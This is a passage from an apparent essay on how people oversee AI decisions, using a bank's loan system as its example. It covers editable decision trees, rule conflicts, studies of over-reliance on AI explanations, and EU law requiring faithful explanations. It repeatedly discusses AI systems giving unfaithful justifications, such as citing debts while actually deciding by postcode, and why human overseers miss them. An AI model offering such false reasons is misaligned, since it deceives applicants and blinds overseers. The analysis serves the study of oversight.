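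An overseer can work out the effect of a binding edit by reading the rules, as long as there are few enough of them, but she has to measure the effect of an influencing edit. Suppose the bank penalises its network for using postcodes. The retrained network may still use them a little, or it may rely on the branch where people applied, which carries much the same information. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, full feedback reduced the average difference between the explanations and the correct ones by 73%.

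Retraining can also change decisions that nobody complained about, and the next round of training may undo the improvement unless engineers keep the penalty. With a written rule, the bank can at least compare the old and new versions line by line.

But a binding edit takes effect even when it is a mistake. If someone at the bank types 10,000 instead of 1,000 into the small-loans rule, that same day the engine will start lending up to 10,000 euros to people with prior defaults. A binding edit also controls only what the system does with its symbols, not whether those symbols are correct. The autonomous ambulance was following a binding rule when it drove on towards a pedestrian mislabelled as a red light.

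### Editing a tree that becomes a network

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of edit in a system called CoExplain. The system displays a trained network's behaviour as a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as "Is the applicant at least 40?" At first the tree is a surrogate for the network. After a user edits the tree, the software converts it into a new network, which makes the later decisions.

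The conversion gives each question two neurons, one for yes and one for no. If p and q are the values for two questions on the same path, the path gets

max(0, p + q − 1),

which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if either fails. When several paths lead to the same decision, the network adds their values and caps the total at 1. To make the result trainable, the software replaces each abrupt switch from no to yes with a smooth curve. An applicant just above two thresholds might score 0.7 on each and only 0.4 for the path, so the network can depart from the tree in borderline cases. In the study below, the displayed trees and their networks agreed in about 97% of cases.

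Users can then ask the software to improve their tree by training the network on data. In the cautious mode, training adjusts only the thresholds, and users can lock any of them. In the more radical mode, training can reorganise the whole tree, subject to two penalties. One applies when the new tree makes different decisions from the user's tree, and the other grows with the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other.

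Training cannot move a locked threshold. For reorganisation, Chen and colleagues decided that freezing the rules a user wants to protect could reduce accuracy too much, so they raised the penalty for changing those rules instead. The software can still change a rule protected this way, but a user who doesn't know the difference may think the rule is safe. One participant in the study complained that the improved tree had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms, which he wanted it to use when predicting house prices.

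### What 43 people did with their trees

Chen and colleagues tested the system with 43 people from a university. Of these, 15 could only read the tree, 14 edited it by hand, and 14 edited it with CoExplain's help. Each participant worked on three tasks, judging people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five attributes.

For each task, the researchers divided the data into two sets with different patterns. They trained the original model on one set and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other set (the target data). Participants then predicted the model's decision in 20 cases, first without seeing the tree and then with it.

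| Task | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, without the tree | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, with the tree | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices, without the tree | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices, with the tree | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease, without the tree | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, with the tree | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

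The figures are the share of cases in which the participant's prediction matched the model's decision. People who had edited the tree did much better, even when they couldn't see it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people remember better what they have produced themselves. The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the editors had changed the model to suit their own thinking and so could often predict its decision by saying what they would have decided. Either way, their better predictions are useful to an overseer.

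The accuracy of the models themselves depended on which data the researchers used to test them.

| Test data | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |

Both kinds of editing produced large average gains on the target data, but the gains varied widely between tasks, and the type of interface had no statistically significant overall effect. Participants could also see the guideline rule, so they could have improved the model by copying it into the tree, without any insight of their own. The experiment therefore tests whether people can transfer a rule they have been given into a network, much as a bank's staff would when the board issues a new lending policy.

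Editing also lowered accuracy on the original data, by 19.1 percentage points when done by hand and by 9 points with CoExplain. Going by these averages, hand editing improves overall accuracy only if at least 47% of later cases resemble the target data, while the threshold with CoExplain is 26%.

Participants spent a little over three minutes on a task with CoExplain, compared with about seven when they worked by hand. On the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues estimated that a person would need about 16 minutes to label enough examples for ordinary retraining to improve the model as much. By editing one rule, a person can convey what would otherwise take well over a hundred labelled cases.

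The study used trees with at most four levels and 16 end points. Participants did not have to find the right rule among thousands or consider what a colleague had assumed.

### Wrong edits

The same efficiency makes a wrong edit more harmful than a wrongly overruled decision, which affects only one applicant. Suppose an officer raises the minimum time in a job from one year to two because this seems prudent. If 800 of the bank's 10,000 yearly applicants fall between the two limits and 90% of them would have repaid, the bank will turn away 720 good customers a year, and each refusal will come with a faithful justification that cites the new limit.

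An earlier 14-person study by Chen and colleagues suggests how such edits come about. Most participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. Many also had trouble choosing thresholds. They might be sure that blood pressure mattered, for example, but not know what a normal value was. The participants were lay people. A cardiologist would presumably have chosen better thresholds, but the study doesn't show whether experts would be more willing to give up a favourite rule that the data contradict.

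CoExplain can correct some mistakes, because training on data moves a badly chosen threshold towards a better one. Chen and colleagues describe this as a partial safeguard, since overconfident users may insist on wrong rules and others may accept bad suggestions. It also works only if the data are a better guide than the user. If the bank removes postcodes from a rule because its past decisions were unfair, training on those decisions will tend to bring postcodes back in some form, so the bank needs an edit that training cannot undo.

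### When a new rule contradicts an old one

Even a correct edit may conflict with existing rules. Belief revision, a branch of logic that grew out of work by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, studies how a set of statements should change to include a new one. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) applies it to rules that users offer as feedback on a system's explanations.

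In their framework, two rules conflict if some possible case falls under both and no decision satisfies both. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a prior default, and an officer adds a rule that approves every loan under 1,000 euros. The two rules conflict when an applicant with a prior default asks for 800 euros. Logicians have proposed several requirements for revising rules well.

| Requirement | What it demands |
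|---|---|
| Success | The new rule is in force afterwards. |
| Consistency | No two rules conflict afterwards. |
| Inclusion | The revised set contains only old rules and the new rule. |
| Relevance | An old rule goes only if keeping it would cause a conflict. |
| Uniformity | Two new rules that conflict with the old ones in exactly the same way leave the same old rules in place. |

Success, consistency and inclusion together force the bank to delete its rule on defaults, though each requirement looks reasonable on its own. The deleted rule would no longer stop someone with a default from borrowing 50,000 euros. The sensible solution would be to narrow the rule so that it refuses only people with a default who ask for 1,000 euros or more. Inclusion forbids this, because the narrowed rule is neither an old rule nor the new one. Rago and Martinez therefore propose looser versions of inclusion,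 which allow old rules to be adapted to the new one.

If success gives way instead, the new rule must cover fewer cases or be dropped. Rago and Martinez suggest that the choice should depend on the system's stage of development. While a developer is still debugging the system, the new rule should take priority. When a group of users is evaluating it, either the new rule or the existing ones may have to give way. Once a company has deployed it to many users, the existing rules should take priority, partly for legal reasons, and a new rule should mainly fill gaps. The officer's rule would then approve small loans only for people without a default, and the man who wants 800 euros would still be refused.

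That is a sensible way to treat suggestions from the public, but it works poorly for overseers, who mostly deal with systems in use. If the bank's credit committee decides to lend small sums to people with defaults, the committee's authority should give its rule priority, whatever stage the system has reached. Accepting only part of a rule can also be unfair. Rago and Martinez warn that the accepted part might cover only some of the people the user had in mind, such as an ethnic minority.

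Overseers can also add rules that conflict. Suppose one officer adds a rule that approves anyone with a guarantor, and another adds a rule that refuses anyone with a default. If the newest rule always takes precedence, the decision on an applicant with both a guarantor and a default depends on which officer made the later edit. The officers may not know about each other's rules. Rago and Martinez treat each piece of feedback separately and leave sequences of edits to future work. Before accepting an edit, the bank could use a solver to find such conflicts, then ask someone with authority over both officers to resolve them.

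Resolving every conflict in the written rules may still not change what the system does. In Rago and Martinez's framework, feedback revises a logical description of the classifier but not the classifier itself. They measure the gap by a rule's coherence, which is the share of known cases covered by the rule in which the classifier's decision agrees with it. If 200 past applicants asked for less than 1,000 euros and the classifier refuses 60 of them, the officer's new rule has a coherence of 70%. She would read in the revised rules that the bank approves all small loans, but the classifier would still refuse three in ten of these applicants. Rago and Martinez suggest using this kind of measure to decide when to retrain the classifier.

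## What overseers do with justifications

Every repair described so far began with a person noticing that something was wrong. The doctor using TEIRESIAS rejected a diagnosis, and the loan officer found a default that the network had missed. The argument's fifth premise is that overseers notice bad justifications and can act on them. Acting also takes authority and time, but experiments can test whether overseers notice. Most of these experiments compare people who see a system's decision and a reason for it with people who see only the decision.

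Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a justification helped. Suppose a loan system is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and an officer working alone is right about 75. If she accepts every recommendation, she will also be right about 90, but she will have caught none of the system's ten mistakes. A justification that merely persuaded her to accept them all would look like a success by this measure. Researchers therefore also measure over-reliance, which is accepting a system's decision when it is wrong. A good justification should make people reject more of the wrong decisions without making them reject more of the right ones.

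### Early experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help across a series of experiments. Some participants saw how the model calculated a price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its outputs. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. Understanding how a system works is evidently a different skill from catching its errors, so testing people's understanding doesn't show whether they can catch errors.

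In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. One task was to judge whether a review was positive. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

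Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of human-AI teams compared results with and without explanations. About half of the results involved an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that, on average, providing one did not significantly improve decisions. Explanations may still help in some conditions.

### Whether people read them

One reason for the weak results may be that people barely look at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 lay participants who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants studied a table of grades, credits, debts and family background, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. One group saw only the suggestion. The other three also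 saw how much each item in the table had influenced it, shown by coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text.

In one explanation shown to the groups with bar charts and texts, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. This probably exaggerates how little people read, because the instruction came in the easiest task, where everyone had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. Some may also have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake. But the timings also suggest that participants read little. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

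Someone who only wants the right answer can sensibly skip the explanation, but skipping it is a serious weakness in an overseer. An officer who agrees with a refusal has little cause to read the explanation, so she will probably miss a reasoning shortcut like the one that gave the woman with an old default a false reason.

When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched to its answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. Explanations did little to widen this gap. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanations were persuasive but hardly helped these readers tell good advice from bad. Readers with experience of AI switched less often, at 51.1% and 36.9%, which is about the same gap as for all participants.

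The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, though this estimate is very uncertain. The comparison is also flawed because the groups with texts and bar charts took part in a later round that used a different AI model. Spillner and colleagues had set out to study something else and explored these patterns afterwards, so they need confirming. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% for first choices to 72.3% for final ones. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 tasks, or 73%, so participants could have done as well by accepting everything it suggested.

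### Mistakes that are nearly right

People are more likely to need an explanation when they can't judge a case at a glance. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied one such task, reporting illegal posts on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such posts, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. The 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, went through a feed of 12 posts. Two of the posts were illegal, and participants had to choose which provision of German law each had broken.

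A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One provision with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
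| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The gain when the AI was wrong is large. The loss when it was right may be due to chance, but it would matter to a bank whose system is usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and loan officers behave like these participants. With arguments on both sides, they would decide 37 of the 50 correctly instead of 23, but they would get about 45 more of the other 950 wrong. Total correct decisions would rise only if the system were wrong more than about 14% of the time. A bank might still prefer two-sided arguments if the system's mistakes cost more than its officers' mistakes do.

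The researchers also varied how far the wrong suggestions were from the right answer. Near misses, such as classing incitement to hatred as incitement to crime, were the most harmful, and legally irrelevant suggestions, such as forgery of data, were the least. Presenting both sides helped most against near misses.

Many of the faults a bank has to worry about produce justifications that are nearly right. When a solver applies the lending rule without its five-year limit, for example, the justification cites a real default and a rule that closely resembles the bank's policy. An officer would spot an absurd reason for refusal much more easily.

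The experiment had no group that saw a suggestion without a rationale, so it can't show whether people went wrong because of the rationale or because the interface had already highlighted an answer. In the two-sided arguments, the researchers gave the wrong provision the stronger support, which makes the 74% more impressive. Neither kind of help reliably improved the reasons participants wrote in their reports, which two coders rated for legal coverage and depth, so someone who corrects the AI may still leave a poor record of why.

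### Which steps readers think mattered

A chain of thought presents a different difficulty, because an overseer has to work out which of its many sentences affected the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can do this. They took the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems and deleted one sentence at a time. If the deletion changed the meaning of a later sentence when the model wrote it again, they concluded that the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

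Eighty participants with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and the target depended on exactly one of the four. As a hint, participants saw how the model had continued when that sentence was missing.

Participants averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. They scored 37.8% on R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Neither a technical education nor spending longer on a question helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only ten of them.

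These results cover less than they seem to. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence in which the model wrote that it would break the problem down step by step, although one that mentions the 60 metres looks like the obvious choice. Without the correct sentence, the model started to write about what it should find first. It may well have reached the same total anyway, since the sprint length was still in the question.

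The test thus counts changes in what the model writes next, even if they don't affect its answer. A loan officer mainly needs to know which facts decided an application, and readers might do better at identifying those. The experiment is still a reason not to settle the matter by majority vote, since several officers may agree on how a chain of thought led to a refusal and all be wrong.

### What a justification can add

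Guo and colleagues offer a way to predict when an explanation will help. They treat it as information for a particular decision and calculate how much it could improve that decision. On their account, an explanation is valuable only if it gives the person information she lacks or helps her use information she already has.

They begin with a perfect reasoner, who knows how likely every outcome is, given any set of facts, and always chooses the best action. Let x be everything in an applicant's file, a the decision, s the truth that matters (such as whether the applicant would repay) and u(a, s) the score for making decision a when the truth is s. The perfect reasoner's average score with the files is

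R_X = E_x [ max_a E( u(a, s) | x ) ].

For each file, the reasoner finds the decision with the highest expected score, and R_X is the average of those scores over all files.

The system computes its decision from the file, then its justification from the file and the decision. If the file includes everything the system used, a perfect reasoner with the file could work out anything the justification contains, and Guo and colleagues prove that the justification then adds nothing to R_X. In that case, justifications can help only because real officers reason imperfectly. They overlook entries, run out of time, or don't know what a fact implies.

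Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay, and the score is the share of correct decisions.

| What the perfect reasoner sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 50% |
| Only the officer's decision, made without a justification | 80% |
| The officer's decision and the justification | 84% |
| The whole file | 90% |

The file is worth 40 percentage points, and the officer's decisions already reflect 30 of them, so she could improve by ten. The justification contains information worth four of those points. It can help her gain the other six only by getting her to use the file better, for instance by directing her to an entry on page 37. If an experiment found that officers improved by two points, the justification would have achieved a fifth of the possible improvement. If their decisions had already been worth 89%, they could hardly have improved, so finding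 no improvement would be weak evidence against the justification.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were bad at this without explanations, and their decisions reflected only about a fifth of what a perfect reasoner could gain from the text. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues on reviews of books and beer, the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected.

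| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlighting of words that influenced the AI | +10 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlighting of random words | +7 |
| Positive or negative reviews | Four kinds of explanation | −2 to +1 |

The results fit the account, but Guo and colleagues already knew the results, and two experiments are a small test. They believe their method would have predicted the failure on book and beer reviews. A bank could use the method the same way, by having a few officers decide cases without justifications and then checking what the justifications could add.

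The benefit of the random highlighting is harder to explain, because it carried no information about the AI's reasons. People still improved almost as much with it as with the real highlighting, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Perhaps anything that resembles a reason makes people follow the AI more often, which raises their accuracy if the AI is better at the task than they are. They would then make better decisions overall but catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

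The method also requires knowing the right answers. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it could only estimate some of these figures. A justification that doesn't help an overseer decide about one applicant may still help them find a fault in the system.

Guo and colleagues can handle this second use by changing the decision they score. In one demonstration, the task was to judge whether developers had trained a model on toxic comments, given some text and the most important features of the model's internal activity. Showing three features improved accuracy by two percentage points, and showing five improved it by four, although a perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing from features beyond the third. A language model replaced the human auditors, so the demonstration is no evidence of what people would do.

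### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) provides some of the best evidence in favour of explanations. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, rather than simply trusting machines too much. The results support this, since over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when solving the maze was hard and checking the AI's route was easy.

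Fok and Weld conclude more generally that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree. A note that the loan system is often wrong about self-employed people wouldn't help the officer verify its answer on a plumber's application, but it could lead her to rely more on her own reading of his tax returns. This is a fair objection to "only", but an officer can't do much with a reason about a particular applicant unless she can check it.

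The loan engine's trace should make some checks very quick. If it lists a prior default as the ground for a refusal and links to the entry in the credit file, the officer can check that entry in a minute instead of reading 40 pages. An approval takes longer to check because it depends on there being no default, which she can confirm only by going through the whole credit history. Traces may therefore help officers catch more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals.

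Long traces are cheaper to check if software can shorten them safely. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, studied two ways of doing this. Removal drops a detail that makes no difference, and clustering merges several details that lead to the same result. If every loan applicant is an adult, for example, the trace can leave out the age check. If a permanent contract and a civil service post both count as a stable job, the trace can present them as a single condition. Let P be the program's rules, F the facts of a case and m the simplification. AS stands for the program's answer sets, which are the sets of facts and conclusions that it accepts. The simplification is safe for a given collection of cases if

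m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)) for every case F in the collection.

This means that simplifying the program's results gives the same outcome as running a simplified program on simplified facts.

In their experiment, 99 online participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations from a logic program, then classified six new specimens without explanations. People whose explanations used clustering classified the new specimens significantly more accurately than people with full explanations. Removal alone did not significantly affect accuracy. The group whose explanations used both methods was also faster than the group with full explanations. Participants with simplified explanations were not significantly more confident, and they didn't rate the explanations as more useful. A bank that only asked its officers which version they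 preferred might therefore miss the benefit.

The participants were learning a correct rule rather than looking for mistakes, and a shorter trace could make some mistakes harder to find. A detail that is irrelevant in one set of cases may matter in the next. If the bank began receiving applications from 17-year-olds, a trace that omitted the age check would not show the officer whether the engine had applied it.

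A bank can also change when officers see the advice. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that push people to think for themselves, for example by asking for their own decision first. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The interfaces may also lead officers to reject good advice as well as bad. In the student predictions, participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less willing to give it up.

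### Who took part

None of these experiments used a neuro-symbolic system. Saribatur and colleagues came closest, but a purely symbolic program produced their explanations, so there was no neural network that could misidentify a flower. In the study of illegal posts, a language model wrote the arguments and the researchers planted the errors. In the CoExplain study, people edited a decision tree that then became a network, but the study measured how well they could predict the system's decisions, not how many bad decisions they caught. There is therefore only indirect evidence that a trace of concepts and rules would help an overseer notice a misidentified concept.

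Most participants were also lay people recruited online, with little at stake beyond a small bonus. Loan officers know more about lending and might recognise a near miss that a lay person would accept. They also handle similar files every day, and after hundreds of correct recommendations they may read the reasons even less carefully than the participants did.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops where experts in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI that graded student tests. The experts received 82 answers with the AI's marks and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check them, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer themselves, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches like learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases, and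 they wanted to know more about how it had reached its marks. The researchers explored what experts need and didn't compare how many errors the experts caught with and without justifications.

A bank could make that comparison with its own officers. It might take 400 old files and plant 40 faults in the system's output: 20 wrong decisions caused by a misread fact and 20 right decisions with a false reason. Half the officers would see the traces and half would see only the decisions. The bank would count how many wrong decisions each group corrected and how many right ones it overturned. It would also count how many of the 20 false reasons the group with traces reported, since officers who agree with a decision have little incentive to check its trace.

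## What law and accountability require of a justification

An officer who notices a false reason also needs the power to do something about it, which is the other half of the fifth premise. She gets that power mainly from her employer and the law. But a stated reason may also give people some power over a system, even if it doesn't describe how the system decided, because they can hold the bank to it. This is probably the best reply to the evidence that models often leave out or invent the causes of their decisions.

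### Reasons that bind an institution

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a bank refuses a man a loan because his debt payments exceed 40% of his income, the same reason applies to everyone above 40%, including people who have not yet applied. By giving this reason, the bank commits itself to refusing them too, unless it has good grounds for treating them differently.

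Applied to AI, the reply needs three premises.

1. Officials' stated reasons need not report the psychology behind their decisions.
2. Those reasons still help people govern officials, because they commit an institution to treating like cases alike.
3. An AI system's stated reasons can commit the institution that uses it in the same way.

If all three hold, even an unfaithful justification can help people govern a system.

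The first premise is mostly right. A judge may feel sure of the outcome before she has worked out why, and an appeal court will examine her written judgment, not her state of mind. But the law sometimes looks for the real cause of a decision. An employer who dismisses a woman for being pregnant can't escape liability by citing her lateness, even if she was often late. A bank that refused people loans because of their ethnic origin would also be liable, even if it cited their debts.

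The second premise depends on the institutions around the judge. Courts publish judgments, lawyers search them for cases that help their clients, and appeal courts overturn decisions that depart from earlier ones without good reason. Without these institutions, a judge could apply a different standard every week without anyone finding out.

A bank has no such institutions unless it builds them. Suppose its model refuses a man with a debt ratio of 0.43, and his letter says that the bank doesn't lend above 0.4. In the same week, the model approves a woman with a ratio of 0.45 and cites her stable job. A different officer reviews each file. One confirms that 0.43 is above 0.4, and the other confirms that the woman has a stable job. Neither finds anything wrong, although the bank has broken the commitment it made in the man's letter.

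Someone who can search all the files would easily find the breach. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have ratios above 0.4, and the model refuses 120 of them and approves 80. If the bank records the ratio for approvals as well as refusals, a search for approvals with ratios above 0.4 will list all 80.

The bank may reply that the woman had a guarantor. Schauer's commitments allow for exceptions, but a language model can find some difference between any two applicants, so the bank has to apply its exception consistently as well. If 50 of the 80 approved applicants have guarantors, the exception leaves 30 approvals unexplained. If 10 of the 120 refused applicants have guarantors, the bank has to explain those refusals too.

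Finding these 40 decisions doesn't stop the model from making more like them. Someone needs the authority to reverse them, and the bank then has to change the system or check every new decision against the rule. Suppose it adds an engine that refuses anyone with a ratio above 0.4 and no guarantor, whatever the model recommends. Because the rule is now part of the system, the stated reason is enough to determine the decision for those applicants, which makes it a faithful justification.

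The reply therefore works only to the extent that the bank enforces its stated reasons, and full enforcement restores much of the faithfulness that the reply was meant to make unnecessary. With partial enforcement, unfaithful reasons are still somewhat useful, because auditors can test decisions against them and applicants can appeal to them. But they are a poor guide to fixing the model. If the model actually responds to postcodes, the 40 decisions show that something is wrong with the stated reason, but not that postcodes are the cause.

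### Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

Zerilli and colleagues extend the comparison with officials in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Much human decision-making is opaque, even to the person deciding. When we ask an official to justify a decision, we expect her to explain her beliefs and goals, not describe her neurons. They therefore consider it a double standard to require an AI system to reveal its internal workings.

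This is a good argument against requiring a description of every weight in a network, but it doesn't justify giving a false reason. "Your debts are too high" is the kind of explanation people give one another, but it is a false explanation if the system decided by postcode. We would also object to a human loan officer who did the same.

There are also reasons to test machines more strictly than people. A biased model can affect every applicant, not just those whose files one officer handles. The bank can also run the model on the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, whereas an officer would recognise the file the second time. It is fair to require this evidence only for the model, because the bank can't easily get it for an officer.

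In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for a much stricter standard, under which developers would use models that people can read directly. She says a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

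Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts such as a table of incomes, debts and defaults. If a readable rule predicts repayment as well as the bank's language model does, the bank has little excuse for using the language model and then arguing about whether its reasons are faithful. The case for the readable rule is weaker when a network must first extract the facts from payslips and letters, since the network may have learned the wrong meaning for "stable job".

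The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zerilli and colleagues compare AI with people, while Rudin compares opaque models with readable ones. A bank could accept that its officers' reasoning is opaque too and still have to show why it needs an opaque model rather than a readable one.

### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons raised the related question of how a person can be responsible for what a machine does. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 the concept was a central theme in United Nations talks.

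Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the term a philosophical basis in 2018, starting from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu explain the theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions from this for systems that include both people and machines. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

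Whether a system tracks the bank's reasons depends on how it behaves, so no statement can establish it. A model that writes excellent letters may not track those reasons at all, and the loan engine would track them just as well if it printed nothing. The overseer can still use a justification to decide what to test. If the letter cites a default, she can remove the default from the file and see whether the system approves the loan. She should also change facts that ought not to matter, such as the postcode, even if the letter doesn't mention them.

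A justification helps with tracing if it leads to a person. A trace that cites the lending rule can include the rule's version number, and the bank's records can show that the credit committee approved that version in March. A committee member can then explain and defend the rule. A reason that a language model composed for one letter has no such author. The officer who signs the letter could take responsibility for it, but she satisfies the tracing condition only if she understands how the system behaves.

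Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and is hard to apply directly in legislation. EU law has more specific requirements for the people who use AI systems and the people affected by them.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

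Rudin complained in 2019 that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be faithful to the model. The leading judgment on this is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court hearing the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked the Court of Justice what an explanation must contain.

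The court held that the woman has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency must explain how it reached the real result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and the agency can't use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In a case like hers, explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

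The words "actually applied" rule out a rationalisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires something close to faithfulness, though it doesn't use that term, and the explanation must be in a form an ordinary reader can follow.

A statement about how different data would have changed a decision can be true and still omit a factor that affected it. Suppose a bank's system awards one point for each 100 euros of monthly income, subtracts six points for certain postcodes and lends to anyone with at least 20. A woman who earns 2,400 euros and lives in one of those postcodes gets 24 − 6 = 18 points. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 2,600 euros. She would also have got it at her current income if she lived outside those postcodes. The statement about income alone probably wouldn't satisfy the court, because she couldn't tell from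 it that the system had used her postcode.

A bank that uses a rule engine could explain a decision by translating the engine's trace into plain language. Explaining a decision is harder when a language model makes it directly, because the bank may not know what procedure the model applied and can't safely rely on the model's own account.

Checking whether an explanation is true is harder still. The Austrian court's expert wanted the woman to receive the data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals that determined those values. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. Such a list would let her compare cases, and the same kind of comparison exposes the bank's two inconsistent loans.

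The Court of Justice did not make such a list a general requirement. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. An applicant may therefore have to depend on an authority to compare cases for her.

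The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions cover more than that phrase suggests. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rules may therefore still cover the score when a loan officer signs the refusal.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

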